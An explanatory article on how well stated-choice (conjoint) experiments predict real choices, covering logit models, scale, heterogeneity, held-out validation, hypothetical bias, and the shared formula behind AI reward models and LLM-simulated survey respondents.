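# How well stated-choice experiments predict actual choices, and what this means for AI preference models

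## From survey choices to predicted shares

A stated-choice experiment is a survey in which people repeatedly choose among described options, such as three laptops at different prices, two vaccines, or a toll road and a slower free one. Researchers fit a statistical model to the answers and use it to predict what the same people, or a whole market, will choose. Market researchers call the method choice-based conjoint analysis, while economists working on health, transport or the environment more often call it a discrete choice experiment. The method is most useful when there is no record of real choices because the product or road is still being planned.

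Respondents in stated-choice experiments usually bear no consequences for their answers, so a model of what they say they would choose may not predict what they do choose. Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues (2021), in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, treat how well such models predict real choices as arguably the most fundamental question about the method. The question now also arises in artificial intelligence, where developers of language models collect judgments about which of two answers is better, fit a model to those judgments, and train the language model to produce answers that score well on it. The formula they commonly use is a special case of the one market researchers use.

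### The survey

A stated-choice experiment describes each option by its attributes, which are features that vary between options, such as price or screen size. Each attribute takes one of a few values, called levels. *Understanding the Value of Conjoint Analysis* (Orme, 2019) gives a typical choice task with three laptops. The first is a Dell with a 2,000 GB drive, 15 hours of battery life and a 14-inch screen for $1,199. The second is an Acer with half the storage and 10 hours of battery life for $899, and the third is a small HP with 7 hours of battery life for $599. The respondent can also choose "none", which means they would put off buying if these were the only laptops available.

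A choice task makes people trade battery life against processor speed. Asking them to rate how important each feature is would be quicker, but Orme objects that respondents spend about five seconds on each item and rate nearly everything as important. He adds that researchers cannot tell from the ratings how much battery life a buyer would give up for a faster processor. Without the "none" box, the researcher would learn which laptop people like best but not whether they would buy one at all.

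In *Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis*, Eggers, Sattler and colleagues (2022) work through a small study of e-book readers, using simulated answers. The devices vary in storage (4, 8 or 16 GB), screen size (5, 6 or 7 inches), colour (black, white or silver) and price (€79, €99, €119 or €139). These four attributes combine into 108 possible devices and more than 200,000 possible sets of three, so each respondent can see only a small fraction of the sets. The researcher picks sets using an experimental design in which each level appears equally often and the levels of different attributes vary independently. In shops, more storage usually comes with a higher price. The design removes that link, so the analyst can separate the effects of storage and price. Each of the 200 respondents answers ten tasks, with three devices and a "none" option in every task. Ten tasks is not unusual. Of 42 studies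 that Eggers and colleagues counted in one leading marketing journal, 13 used ten tasks or fewer and another 14 used between 11 and 15. Longer surveys give more data per person but tire respondents.

### Random utility and the logit formula

Analysts usually predict choices from survey data using random utility theory, in which a person attaches a utility to each option and picks the option with the highest utility. Analysts can model only part of that utility, so they write it as U = V + e. The systematic part, V, is the sum of the part-worths, which are the estimated values of the levels that make up the option. The error, e, covers everything else, including features the survey left out, fatigue, misreading, and tastes that differ from those in the model. Adding up part-worths is a strong assumption because it means that a low enough price can make up for any defect.

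The economist Daniel McFadden set out the standard model in a working paper, *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior* (McFadden, 1972). In his later account in Access Magazine, people's tastes vary, and costs and other attributes determine the tipping point between those who drive and those who take the bus. An analyst who cannot see individual tastes can still calculate the probability of each choice. Earlier psychologists had reached similar formulas by treating choice itself as random. McFadden instead treated each person's choice as deterministic and attributed the randomness to what the analyst could not observe, according to the background paper on his award (Nobel Prize, 2018).

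With two options, a person picks the first when V₁ − V₂ is larger than e₂ − e₁. The probability of that depends on how the errors are distributed. If they are independent and follow the Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the difference between two of them follows a logistic curve, and for any number of options the probability of choosing option i takes a simple form:

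P(i) = exp(Vᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(Vⱼ)

In the logit model, the chance of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its utility. Dividing by the sum of the exponentials for all the options makes the chances add up to one. Adding the same constant to every utility leaves the chances unchanged, so they depend only on the differences between utilities.

If three products have utilities of 1, 0.5 and 0, the exponentials of those utilities are 2.72, 1.65 and 1, which sum to 5.37. Dividing each exponential by the sum gives shares of about 51%, 31% and 19%.

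The analyst uses the same formula to estimate the part-worths from respondents' choices. For any candidate set of part-worths, the formula gives the probability of each choice that respondents made. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the set that makes the product of these probabilities largest. In the e-book study, random guessing would give each observed choice a probability of 25%. The fitted model raises the geometric average to about 32%, which is a real improvement, but the error term still accounts for much of each individual choice.

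Simulating the market then requires only the part-worths and a list of products. A black 6-inch e-reader with 4 GB at €139 has part-worths of −0.389 for storage, 0.446 for the screen, −0.002 for the colour and −0.842 for the price, a total of −0.787. The "none" option has −0.532. The formula gives a share of 43.7% for the e-reader and 56.3% for "none". With 8 GB, the e-reader's share rises to 52.1%. If the maker keeps 4 GB and cuts the price to €79, the share rises to 80.6%. Repeating the calculation over a range of prices gives a demand curve, and adding competitors to the list turns the purchase probability into a share of a simulated market.

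### Scale

One more number sits inside the formula. Written out in full, it is

P(i) = exp(μVᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(μVⱼ)

where μ is the scale. It measures the size of all part-worths relative to random error. As TFResource's *The Multinomial Logit Model* gives it, the variance of the error is π²/(6μ²), so doubling the scale halves the typical error. The three products above then come out very differently:

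| Scale | Product with utility 1 | Product with utility 0.5 | Product with utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 42% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 51% | 31% | 19% |
| 2 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 4 | 87% | 12% | 2% |

The ranking and the trade-offs are the same in every row, and only the shares change. The trade-offs stay the same because scale multiplies the value of storage and the value of a euro by the same factor, which cancels when one is divided by the other. As the scale approaches zero, each product's share approaches a third, and as the scale grows without limit, the best product's share approaches 100%.

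Choice data from a single survey can't be used to distinguish strong preferences with a lot of noise from weak preferences with little noise, because both produce the same answers. Analysts therefore fix the scale, which is higher when choices are less noisy, at one, so the estimated part-worths reflect both preference strength and noise. This makes predicted market shares wrong when the amount of noise differs between the survey and the shop. A bored respondent on the twelfth task may choose more erratically than a shopper spending real money, or a hurried shopper may choose more erratically than a respondent reading a table of features. In the first case the predicted shares are too flat, and in the second they are too extreme, even if the part-worths are in the right proportion to each other. Analysts therefore re-estimate the scale against market data where such data exist.

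### People who differ

The model so far uses one set of part-worths for everybody. The largest omission in such a model is often heterogeneity, the differences in preferences between people or groups. Analysts commonly handle it in three ways.

The simplest approach, a pooled model, ignores differences between respondents and treats all 2,000 choices in the e-book study as if one person had made them. Its part-worths favour a white e-reader with a 6-inch screen.

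A latent-class model instead divides the respondents into a few groups with separate part-worths. The analyst chooses the number of groups. The fitting procedure then alternates between estimating each group's part-worths and estimating how likely each respondent is to belong to each group. With three groups, the average probability of the observed choices in the e-book data rises from 32% to about 36%. The largest group, 59% of respondents, prefers black e-readers with 6-inch screens. A quarter prefer white ones with 5-inch screens, and the remaining 16% prefer white ones with 7-inch screens. The e-reader that the pooled model ranks highest is therefore not the favourite of any group.

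Individual-level models estimate part-worths for each person. Ten answers are too few to estimate each person separately, since the e-book model has ten parameters. Analysts usually use hierarchical Bayes, which estimates how part-worths vary across the whole sample and combines that information with each person's answers. The less clear and consistent a respondent's choices are, the closer their estimates are to the sample average. In the e-book data, the part-worth of white averages 0.445 with a standard deviation of 1.26, so a sizeable minority dislikes white. To simulate a market, the analyst computes each person's choice probabilities and averages them across people.

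### The red bus and the blue bus

The logit formula has a property called independence from irrelevant alternatives (IIA), which means that the ratio of two options' probabilities depends only on those two options. This is because both probabilities have the same denominator, which cancels in the ratio. A new option therefore takes share from all the others in proportion to the shares they had.

In the standard counterexample, half of commuters drive and half take a blue bus. The bus company then adds a second bus, identical except that it is red. Commuters do not care about the colour, so the sensible forecast is that half still drive and the bus riders split evenly between the two buses. The logit model instead predicts a third for each option, which means that some drivers switch to the bus just because a red one was added. *Discrete Choice Modeling* (Betancourt, 2026) works out the general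 case. If r people drive for every one who takes the bus, adding the red bus lowers the predicted share of drivers from r/(1 + r) to r/(r + 2).

A product manager could make the same mistake. If the firm selling the best of the three products above launched an exact copy of it, the formula would raise the firm's combined predicted share from 51% to 67%.

In 1960, before McFadden's model existed, Gérard Debreu raised this kind of objection to a formula of the same form by the psychologist R. Duncan Luce. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, judged the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations". McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, called it only "sometimes undesirable". The property is also useful because it lets an analyst predict choices from sets of options that no respondent ever saw, as a market simulation does, without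 estimating how each option interacts with every other.

A nested logit model loosens IIA by grouping similar options, such as the two buses, and letting their errors be correlated. Another way to loosen it is to model differences between people. For example, half of commuters might drive 90% of the time and the other half 10%, taking the bus otherwise. IIA still holds for each person, but after the red bus arrives the first group drives 82% of the time and the second 5%. The overall share of drivers therefore falls from 50% to 44%, rather than to the 33% predicted if all commuters were alike, and the new bus takes most of its riders from the old one. McFadden and the economist Kenneth Train later proved that a mixture of logit models can approximate any well-behaved random utility model as closely as one likes. Their proof does not establish how much data this takes, or whether a survey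 contains it.

### What there is to predict

"Predicting choices" can mean several different tasks, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Haghani and colleagues list the main ones and complain that studies use so many different tasks that their results are hard to compare.

The least demanding questions are about relative preference: which option people like better, and how much of one attribute they would trade for another. Marginal willingness to pay expresses such a trade-off in money. In the e-book study, each extra euro lowers utility by 0.028, and white is worth 0.478 more than silver. Dividing 0.478 by 0.028 gives the extra amount the average respondent would pay for white, about €17, and scale cancels out in the division.

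The opt-in rate is the share of people who take any of the offered options instead of none. Total willingness to pay is the highest price at which a person would still buy. For the black 4 GB reader, this is around €130, the price at which it ties with "none". Both measures depend on how respondents treat the "none" box. If not buying were worth 0.5 more in a shop than in the survey, perhaps because ticking a box costs nothing, the predicted opt-in rate at €139 would fall from 44% to 32%, and total willingness to pay would fall by about €18. The premium for white over silver would stay at €17, so a researcher who checked only the premium would miss the error.

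Predicting market share requires the most assumptions. The part-worths, scale and substitution between products must be correct, and the survey must include every attribute and competitor that affects buyers. Eggers and colleagues add that buyers must know about all the products, find them equally available and be able to switch freely between them. Orme makes a similar list and notes that many respondents may lack the interest, authority or money to buy. He concludes that conjoint analysis predicts preference and not market share. That is a fair description of what the survey measures, but it also means that any wrong prediction can be blamed on advertising or distribution. Tests that hold advertising and distribution fixed are therefore more informative than simply comparing predictions with sales.

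### Measuring a prediction

Three measures are common in such tests. Researchers often compute them on held-out choices, those not used to fit the model.

The hit rate is the share of individual choices in which the person chose the option with the highest predicted utility. The benchmark is chance, which is 33% with three options and 50% with two. The highest achievable hit rate is often well below 100%. If every person's true choice probabilities for the three products are 51%, 31% and 19%, even a model with exactly those probabilities can achieve a hit rate of only 51%, by predicting the first product every time.

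Mean absolute error measures how accurately a model predicts shares instead of individual choices. It is the average absolute difference between the predicted and actual share of each option. Errors about individuals can cancel out in the shares, so a model can have a poor hit rate and a small mean absolute error. An error of 5 percentage points is modest with three products, whose shares average 33%, but large with ten, whose shares average 10%.

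Correlation measures how closely two lists of numbers follow a straight line, from −1 through 0 to 1. It does not reveal the error that a wrong scale produces. Suppose that a survey model predicts shares of 51%, 31% and 19%, but buyers in the market choose with twice the scale, so the actual shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The correlation is 0.99, yet the mean absolute error is almost 11 percentage points, and a firm that used the forecast to plan production would make about a quarter too few of its most popular product. A high correlation is good evidence that a model orders options correctly and spaces them sensibly, but weak evidence that its predicted shares are right.

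### The same formula in reward models

A reward model is a model fitted to human judgments of AI outputs, whose score developers then use to train or select outputs. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the most common kind. People see a prompt and two answers and mark the one they prefer. The probability that answer i beats answer j follows the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each item a positive strength p:

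P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

Writing each strength as the exponential of a score, p = exp(r), turns this into

P(i beats j) = exp(rᵢ) / [exp(rᵢ) + exp(rⱼ)] = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ)))

This is the two-option logit model with the score r in place of the utility V. McFadden's 1976 survey gives the same expression for a choice between two alternatives. An option that scores 1 higher than the other has a 73% chance of being chosen, just as the best of the three products above would be chosen over the worst 73% of the time if they were the only two on offer.

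Both models are also fitted the same way, by maximum likelihood over recorded choices, but they compute the score differently. A conjoint model adds up part-worths for attributes that a researcher picked in advance. A reward model uses a neural network to turn the prompt and the whole answer into one number, so nobody has to list the attributes, but it is hard to tell which ones affect the score. In its standard form, the reward model is also pooled, with one score per answer whoever the judge is. It has no "none" option, and adding a constant to every score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the comparisons determine how much better one answer is than another but not whether either is good enough.

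The larger difference is in how the estimates are used. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) contrasts two research cultures. Economists focus on estimating what people want, and the best action is a by-product. Engineers in the control tradition typically take the objective as given and look for the action that does best on it. Developers estimate a reward model as an economist would, then use it as an optimization target, which a training or selection process tries to maximize. Lambert calls reward models "proxy objectives" for this reason. A conjoint analyst who searches 108 e-book readers for the most popular one is also optimizing, but over a short list of products built from levels that respondents have seen. A language model in training can produce any text, including text unlike anything the judges compared.

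A developer would therefore want to know more than how accurately a preference model predicts further comparisons of the same kind. Preference grounding here means tying a preference model to choices or outcomes beyond the judgments it was fitted to. For the e-book model, these could be sales. For a reward model that scores programming answers, they could be whether the user kept the code or whether it ran.

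## Predicting held-out answers in the same survey

The most common test of a stated-choice model uses only survey answers. If each respondent answers twelve tasks, the analyst fits the model to ten of them, predicts the other two and counts the correct predictions. Testing the model on the same ten tasks would overstate its accuracy, because a model with enough parameters can fit people's mistakes as well as their preferences. In another version, the analyst predicts the answers of other people who took the same survey. The analyst has no individual part-worths for those people, so he or she compares the predicted share choosing each option with the actual share.

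A few held-out tasks are not enough to distinguish two models that are almost equally good. A guide from Sawtooth Software, which sells conjoint analysis software, cites advice that about five are often enough when the models differ moderately or greatly. Detecting small differences may take fifteen or more.

### Comparing models

Researchers mostly use held-out choices to decide between methods. In 1992 Terry Elrod, Jordan Louviere and Krishnakumar Davey used them to compare models based on ratings with models based on choices. Students evaluated rental apartments that differed in rent, number of bedrooms, distance from the university and safety. The researchers fitted three models to each student's ratings and four logit models to the students' pooled choices. Both approaches predicted the held-out choice shares well, and neither was consistently better.

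Krieger, Green and Umesh (1998), in *Effect of Level of Disaggregation on Conjoint Cross Validations*, cite the choice of attributes to explain why models with one set of part-worths for everybody did as well as models of each student. Nearly everyone prefers a cheaper, safer and closer apartment, so pooling loses little accuracy. The researchers then asked 128 business students to evaluate sporty cars, which also differed in make and colour, where tastes vary. Predictions from the two best individual-level models had an average correlation of about 0.7 with the students' held-out answers, against 0.40 for the pooled model. The pooled model also had the largest errors in predicted choice probabilities, so a method that predicts best for one product may not do so for another.

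Sawtooth Software (2017) describes a larger comparison in the proceedings of its 2016 conference. The firm offered $5,000 to the team that best predicted choices among cruises, and 15 teams entered. About 1,350 people took the survey, and the firm kept 1,200 after removing the fastest and least consistent respondents. Each person completed 21 tasks, each with four cruises that varied in destination, cruise line, length, cabin, ship and price.

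The teams received 15 answers from each of 600 people and had to predict those people's other six. They also had to predict the share of people choosing each option in 21 tasks that the remaining 600 people answered. Each of those tasks included two very similar cruises among its four, and a plain logit model tends to overestimate the combined share of similar options (the red-bus problem).

| Prediction | Hit rate (chance is 25%) | R-squared for shares |
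|---|---|---|
| Average of the best three-quarters of all submissions | 68.9% | 0.916 |
| Winning team | 68.4% | 0.913 |
| Sawtooth Software's default hierarchical Bayes model | 67.3% | 0.904 |
| Last-placed team | 64.9% | 0.889 |

R-squared is the fraction of the variation in actual shares that the predictions account for. The winner, Naji Nassar, assumed that people screen cruises by destination and total cost as well as weighing all the attributes. His typical share error (the root mean square) was 3.22 percentage points, compared with 3.38 for the default model, so months of work by specialists reduced the error by about 5%. The leading teams differed by even less. With 3,600 held-out individual choices, a hit rate of 68% has a standard error of about 0.8 percentage points, so luck may have decided how those teams ranked.

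The share predictions benefited from feedback that a forecaster would not have before a launch. During the competition, teams could see their scores on half of the held-out tasks, and Sawtooth Software adjusted the scale of its own entries to fit that half.

Orme, who organized the competition, suggested that the default model might already predict nearly as well as any model could. The scores alone aren't enough to tell whether this is true, because they don't measure how consistently people answer.

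### The ceiling set by inconsistency

In *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026) measured how consistently people answer by asking them the same question twice. They re-ran eight published political science experiments in which people choose between two options, such as political candidates, immigrants or housing developments. Respondents completed five tasks and then a sixth that repeated the first with the left and right options swapped.

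Depending on the experiment, 73% to 81% of the repeated answers agreed, with an average of 77%. Random answers would agree 50% of the time. Clayton and colleagues had already dropped everyone who failed an attention check, so inattention is not an obvious explanation for the inconsistency. People also didn't seem to notice the repetition, since none of the 9,472 respondents in the whole project mentioned it. Trade-offs seem harder to answer consistently than simple questions. In a separate survey with a week between rounds, 79.5% of conjoint answers agreed, compared with 87% to 97% of answers to direct questions about policy and party.

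Clayton and colleagues assume that each person prefers one of the two options and reports the wrong one with probability τ, independently each time. Two answers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = (1 − τ)² + τ²

Solving for τ gives

τ = [1 − √(2 × agreement − 1)] / 2

If answers agree 80% of the time, the square root is √0.6, or 0.775, and τ is 0.113. This means about 11% of answers differ from the underlying preference. Even a model that predicted every preference correctly would match only 89% of held-out answers.

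| Repeated answers that agree | Answers that depart from the preference | Hit rate of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 16% | 84% |
| 77% | 13% | 87% |
| 80% | 11% | 89% |
| 90% | 5% | 95% |

These ceilings are the highest that the agreement rates allow, because they assume that all choices are equally error-prone. Suppose instead that 60% of tasks are so easy that people always answer them the same way, and the other 40% are toss-ups. Repeated answers still agree 80% of the time, since half of the toss-ups agree by chance. A perfect model would correctly predict all the easy answers and half of the toss-ups, for a hit rate of 80%. For any other mix of easy and hard tasks with 80% agreement, the ceiling is between 80% and 89%.

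Clayton and colleagues looked for pairs of options that produce more errors than others and found no clear pattern. They estimated consistency for 48 pairs of news articles in two samples, and the estimates from the two samples correlated at only 0.23. However, a choice that is hard for one person can be easy for another, and averages over many people would not show this. The logit model implies that people are less consistent when two options are close in utility.

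A hit rate of 80% on two-option tasks may therefore be close to the highest achievable, and the same caution applies to reward models tested on held-out comparisons. The ceiling for the cruise survey is unknown because its tasks had four options and the formula above covers only two.

Errors also make preferences look weaker than they are. If a share p of people prefer an option, the share who choose it is τ + (1 − 2τ)p. This shrinks an attribute's measured effect on that share by a factor of 1 − 2τ, so Clayton and colleagues divide the measured effect by 1 − 2τ. With τ at 0.113, a measured effect of 10 percentage points becomes 12.9. For older surveys with no repeated task, they measure how often people choose the same side in pairs of tasks that differ in fewer and fewer attributes, then extrapolate to identical tasks. In all eight experiments, the extrapolated rate of agreement was close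 to the rate measured directly.

The correction matters most for comparisons between groups, because some groups answer less consistently than others. Suppose a candidate's experience raises support by 10 points among older voters, with τ at 0.1, and by 9 points among younger voters, with τ at 0.2. The corrected effects are 12.5 and 15 points, so experience matters more to the younger voters. Across the eight experiments, the correction reversed about 5% of group differences. In one published result, Republicans objected more than Democrats to admitting migrants who work as house cleaners, but after correction Democrats objected more.

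This correction can make the predicted shares in a market forecast too extreme, because it estimates what people would choose if they never made errors, and actual shoppers do make errors.

### What held-out answers cannot reveal

Asking a question twice reveals only errors that differ between the two answers. A respondent who ignores price in every task answers consistently, and a model can predict those answers well.

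Suppose one laptop's features give it 1 more unit of utility than its rival, and its higher price takes away 0.5 in the survey. The logit formula predicts a 62% share, and the held-out tasks confirm this. If buyers spending their own money care twice as much about price, the laptop's actual share is 50%. The analyst could not have detected this difference from the held-out tasks, or used them to check whether the model's scale is right for a shop, because they had the same wording as the other tasks, received the same kind of attention and required respondents to spend no money.

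The number of options in a task can also change how people choose. In an eye-tracking experiment in the Sawtooth Software proceedings, Martin Meissner, Harmen Oppewal and Joel Huber showed 77 people vacation packages, either two or five at a time. With two packages, people tended to compare them attribute by attribute. With five, they looked over one package at a time, quickly ruled out the worse ones and paid attention to fewer attributes. Part-worths from the two-package tasks predicted later choices among three packages better than those from the five-package tasks. This doesn't show that they would also better predict choices on a travel website with fifty packages, where people may simplify even more.

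Held-out tasks are still useful for checking that answers are coherent and for choosing between models. A model that cannot predict them is unlikely to predict purchases, but success on them is not evidence that it will predict the market accurately. Published comparisons of conjoint methods typically rely on held-out tasks because conclusive market evidence is hard to obtain. A firm usually launches one version of a product at one price, and advertising, distribution and competitors also affect its sales.

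### Language models as respondents

Researchers now also use survey answers to test language models that complete choice tasks in place of respondents, based on a description of each person. Even a model that matched the human survey answers perfectly would predict purchases no better than the survey does. Whether a study compared the model's answers with survey answers or with actual purchases therefore matters as much as the accuracy it reports.

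In *Multi-dimensional Bias in Modeling Multi-dimensional Preferences*, Hung, Midha and colleagues (2026) re-ran six of the eight experiments that Clayton and colleagues had repeated, this time with five language models. They gave each model the demographic details of each original respondent and the options that person saw. All five models closely matched the human answers in how often each attribute level appeared among the chosen options. This is a weak test because that frequency depends largely on how often the survey showed each level, so even random choices would come close.

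The models did worse on harder tests. They usually got the direction of an attribute's effect right, but their errors in estimating its size often exceeded 5 percentage points, which is about the size of a typical effect in such experiments. On individual choices, no model reached the required score of 0.7 in any experiment where Hung and colleagues could compute it. This score is close to the hit rate when choices split evenly between two options. People's own earlier answers would probably have passed, since they matched their later answers 73% to 81% of the time in the repeated experiments. Hung and colleagues deliberately used affordable models, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so stronger current models might do better. But the models may have seen the published results in training, which would inflate their scores.

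Other studies suggest that language models are more useful when they have some human answers. Wang (2025), in *Simulating and Analysing Human Survey Responses with Large Language Models*, simulated answers to stated-choice surveys about energy and found that a person's earlier choices were the most useful input. Longer prompts with more background could make the predictions worse. In *Large Language Models for Market Research*, a study of preferences for COVID-19 vaccines, replacing human answers with simulated ones did not reduce the data needed, because the simulated answers were biased. A statistical method that combined the two reduced data and cost by 24.9% to 79.8%. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Economic Modeling*, use a small human sample to learn the errors in a language model's choices, then correct the rest. They tested this in two experiments, including a large conjoint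 study that, like the energy and vaccine studies, compared predictions with human survey answers rather than purchases.

Several studies outside conjoint analysis also test models against survey answers. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) compared simulated consumers with people's ratings of how likely they were to buy. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) built "digital twins", which are simulations of particular people, from a German household panel and checked them against the panel members' answers. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) used data from people who had answered the same 17 tasks twice, including a pricing study, so a twin's accuracy can be compared with the person's own consistency, which is a fairer benchmark than 100%.

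Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026), in *Your Reviews Replicate You*, built twins of 200 Reddit users from posts about computer monitors and other subjects. They tested the twins against 163 posts, rather than surveys or purchases. In each post, a user stated a preference between two features, such as two types of screen, and the twin had to predict it from earlier posts alone. The paper reports 87.73% accuracy, which would be 143 correct predictions, but it also gives the number correct as 149, which would be 91%. Either figure is well above the 50% expected from guessing. However, always naming the more popular feature might also beat 50%, so accuracy alone does not show how much the twins captured about individuals.

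Purchase records provide a more direct test. Research World's *Synthetic Consumers Are Not Fake Humans* describes a research programme with more than 11,000 simulated interviews. The programme ended by comparing simulated consumers with two years of grocery purchases by 2,500 US households.

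## Hypothetical choices compared with binding ones

To test whether people choose differently when they have to pay, researchers give two groups the same choice tasks but tell only the second group that one of their choices will be binding. Each person in that group might complete 17 tasks, and then the researcher draws one task at random. The person receives the product they chose in that task and pays the listed price, usually with money the researcher provided. If they chose "none", they keep the money.

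Participants don't know in advance which task will count, so their best strategy is to answer each one as if it were the only one. Drawing a single task also means that no participant receives 17 steaks. If the researcher assigns people to the groups at random, any systematic difference between the groups' answers comes from whether the choices were binding. That difference is called hypothetical bias, and making choices binding is the usual form of incentive alignment.

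The same set-up can test whether binding surveys predict actual choices better. Everyone, including the hypothetical group, makes one more choice for real, and the researcher checks how often each group's survey model predicts that choice correctly.

### Dinners, snacks and steaks

Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005), in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*, tested prediction in this way in one experiment with Chinese dinners and another with combinations of snacks. Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues (2024), in *Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint*, list the results of both. In the dinner experiment, with about 27 people per group, the final choice was among 20 dinners or none, so random guessing would be right about 5% of the time. The hypothetical survey predicted 26% of the final choices and the binding survey 48%. In the snack experiment,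 with about 30 people per group and a final choice among 30 combinations or none, the hypothetical survey predicted 13% and the binding survey 18%.

The improvement of 22 percentage points for dinners is large, but with groups this small, its margin of error is about 25 points. The difference for snacks could easily be due to chance. Repeated comparisons provide better evidence. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues list 18 from nine publications between 2005 and 2019, and the binding survey predicted better in almost all of them. In one test with movie streaming, however, the hit rates were 90% for the hypothetical survey and 89% for the binding one. In a test with camcorders, the binding survey was better at predicting an immediate choice, but the two surveys did equally well at predicting a choice two weeks later.

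Jayson Lusk and Ted Schroeder (2004) studied bias in hypothetical choices using ribeye steaks of differing quality. Haghani and colleagues report that the hypothetical choices overstated how likely people were to buy a steak, and therefore their total willingness to pay, but did not significantly bias estimates of marginal willingness to pay for a better steak. A 2006 experiment on salmon produced the same pattern.

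This pattern is a clue to what changes when nobody has to pay. Suppose that an ordinary steak is worth 4 units of utility more than buying nothing, that tenderness adds 1, and that each dollar of the price takes away 0.5. A shopper would then pay up to $8 for an ordinary steak and $10 for a tender one, a premium of $2. If a tender steak at $9 is the only one on offer, the logit formula gives a 62% chance of a purchase. A survey could distort these numbers in several ways:

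| Choices | Most a person would pay for a tender steak | Premium for tenderness | Chance of buying a tender steak at $9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | $10.00 | $2.00 | 62% |
| Survey in which buying anything is worth 1 unit more | $12.00 | $2.00 | 82% |
| Survey in which price matters 20% less | $12.50 | $2.50 | 80% |
| Survey with twice as much random error | $10.00 | $2.00 | 56% |

A general inclination to tick "buy" reproduces the steak result, but a weaker concern about price produces nearly the same result. The weaker concern raises total willingness to pay by $2.50 and the premium by only 50 cents, and an experiment can easily be large enough to detect the first change but too small to detect the second. Finding no significant bias in the premium is therefore only moderate evidence that surveys measure trade-offs accurately. A firm choosing between two versions of a steak can rely on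 hypothetical answers more safely than a firm deciding whether to sell steaks at all.

### How much people overstate

*A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 83 results from 28 studies, each of which used the same method to measure what people said they would pay and what they actually paid. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 1.35, but the mean was 2.60. The ten highest ratios, which average 10.3, account for the gap; the other 73 average 1.54. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic difference between the extreme cases and the rest. A typical survey therefore overstates actual value by about a third, but a researcher planning a new one cannot rule out a much larger error.

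*Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) analysed 115 results from 77 studies of ordinary products and services, excluding public goods such as environmental protection. Stated willingness to pay exceeded actual willingness to pay by 21% on average, though in 16 results people understated what they would pay. The average is lower than Murphy and colleagues' mean partly because Schmidt and Bijmolt averaged the logarithms of the ratios of stated to actual values, which gives extreme results less weight. They also dropped two results in which the stated and actual values differed by a factor of eight or more.

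The size of the overstatement depends on the product. Schmidt and Bijmolt's model predicts that conjoint analysis and similar methods overstate willingness to pay by 19% for everyday goods and by 40% for specialty goods, which people make a particular effort to find. A firm could use these figures to lower its estimates, although the results of individual studies vary widely around them.

Murphy and colleagues' most robust finding is that the ratio rises with the amount people say they would pay. Part of this may be an artefact, because if a sample happens to give unusually high answers, both the stated value and the ratio go up, even if the product is no more expensive than others. Schmidt and Bijmolt avoided this problem by comparing the bias with the amount people actually paid. They found that the bias grew by only 0.02% with each additional dollar, and the statistical support for this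 increase was weak.

### Do choice formats reduce the bias?

The two meta-analyses appear to disagree about choice formats. Murphy and colleagues found less bias in studies that used them, while Schmidt and Bijmolt found more bias with indirect methods, chiefly choice-based conjoint analysis, than with direct questions such as "What is the most you would pay?" For everyday goods, their model predicts an overstatement of 9% for direct questions and 19% for indirect methods.

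Much of the disagreement may come from how the two analyses sorted their studies. Murphy and colleagues counted conjoint analysis as a choice format, along with referendums, payment cards and yes-or-no questions about a single price. A quarter of their results came from the yes-or-no questions. Schmidt and Bijmolt classified asking whether a person would accept a certain price as a direct method. A yes-or-no question with little bias would therefore make choice formats look better in the first analysis and indirect methods look worse by comparison in the second.

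Unlike Murphy and colleagues, Schmidt and Bijmolt included studies that measured stated and actual values by different methods. Thirty of their 115 results used an indirect method, such as a conjoint survey, for the hypothetical value, but only nine used one for the actual value, so at least 21 compared indirect hypothetical answers with real bids in an auction or a lottery. People might give different values in a conjoint survey and an auction even if both were binding, which could explain some of the extra 10 points. Schmidt and Bijmolt found no significant effect of how a study measured actual values, but with only nine indirect cases they could have missed one.

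The analyses also conflict on other points. Murphy and colleagues found more bias among students, although they could not separate this from the effect of answering in a classroom or laboratory. Schmidt and Bijmolt found less bias in all-student samples. Studies that asked the same people both hypothetically and for real had less bias in Murphy and colleagues' analysis and more in Schmidt and Bijmolt's. Either result is easy to explain after the fact, since people might try to be consistent or might react to the contrast between the two questions. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results depend heavily on which variables they include. Neither analysis settles whether conjoint surveys are more biased than direct questions. The steak experiment is more informative about how hypothetical conjoint answers differ from binding ones, because both groups took the same kind of survey.

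Schmidt and Bijmolt suggest a reason why conjoint surveys might overstate willingness to pay by a larger margin. People may answer the first task more or less arbitrarily and then keep their later answers consistent with it. Someone who happens to accept a $12 steak at the start may go on accepting $12 steaks, including in held-out tasks, so those tasks would not reveal the problem.

### Why hypothetical answers differ

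The simplest explanation is that a hypothetical purchase costs nothing. A respondent can "buy" a camera, even one they could not afford, without giving up anything else. Some researchers try to counter this by reminding people of their budgets or warning them that respondents tend to exaggerate. Others adjust the answers afterwards, for example according to how sure respondents are. Murphy and colleagues combined nine studies that reported results with and without such a correction. The median ratio of stated to actual value was 2.66 without it and 1.18 with it. Some of these methods lower the values by calculation, so part of the drop comes from the calculation itself. Reminders and warnings, however, can only work by changing how people answer, which suggests some respondents do not think about the cost unless prompted.

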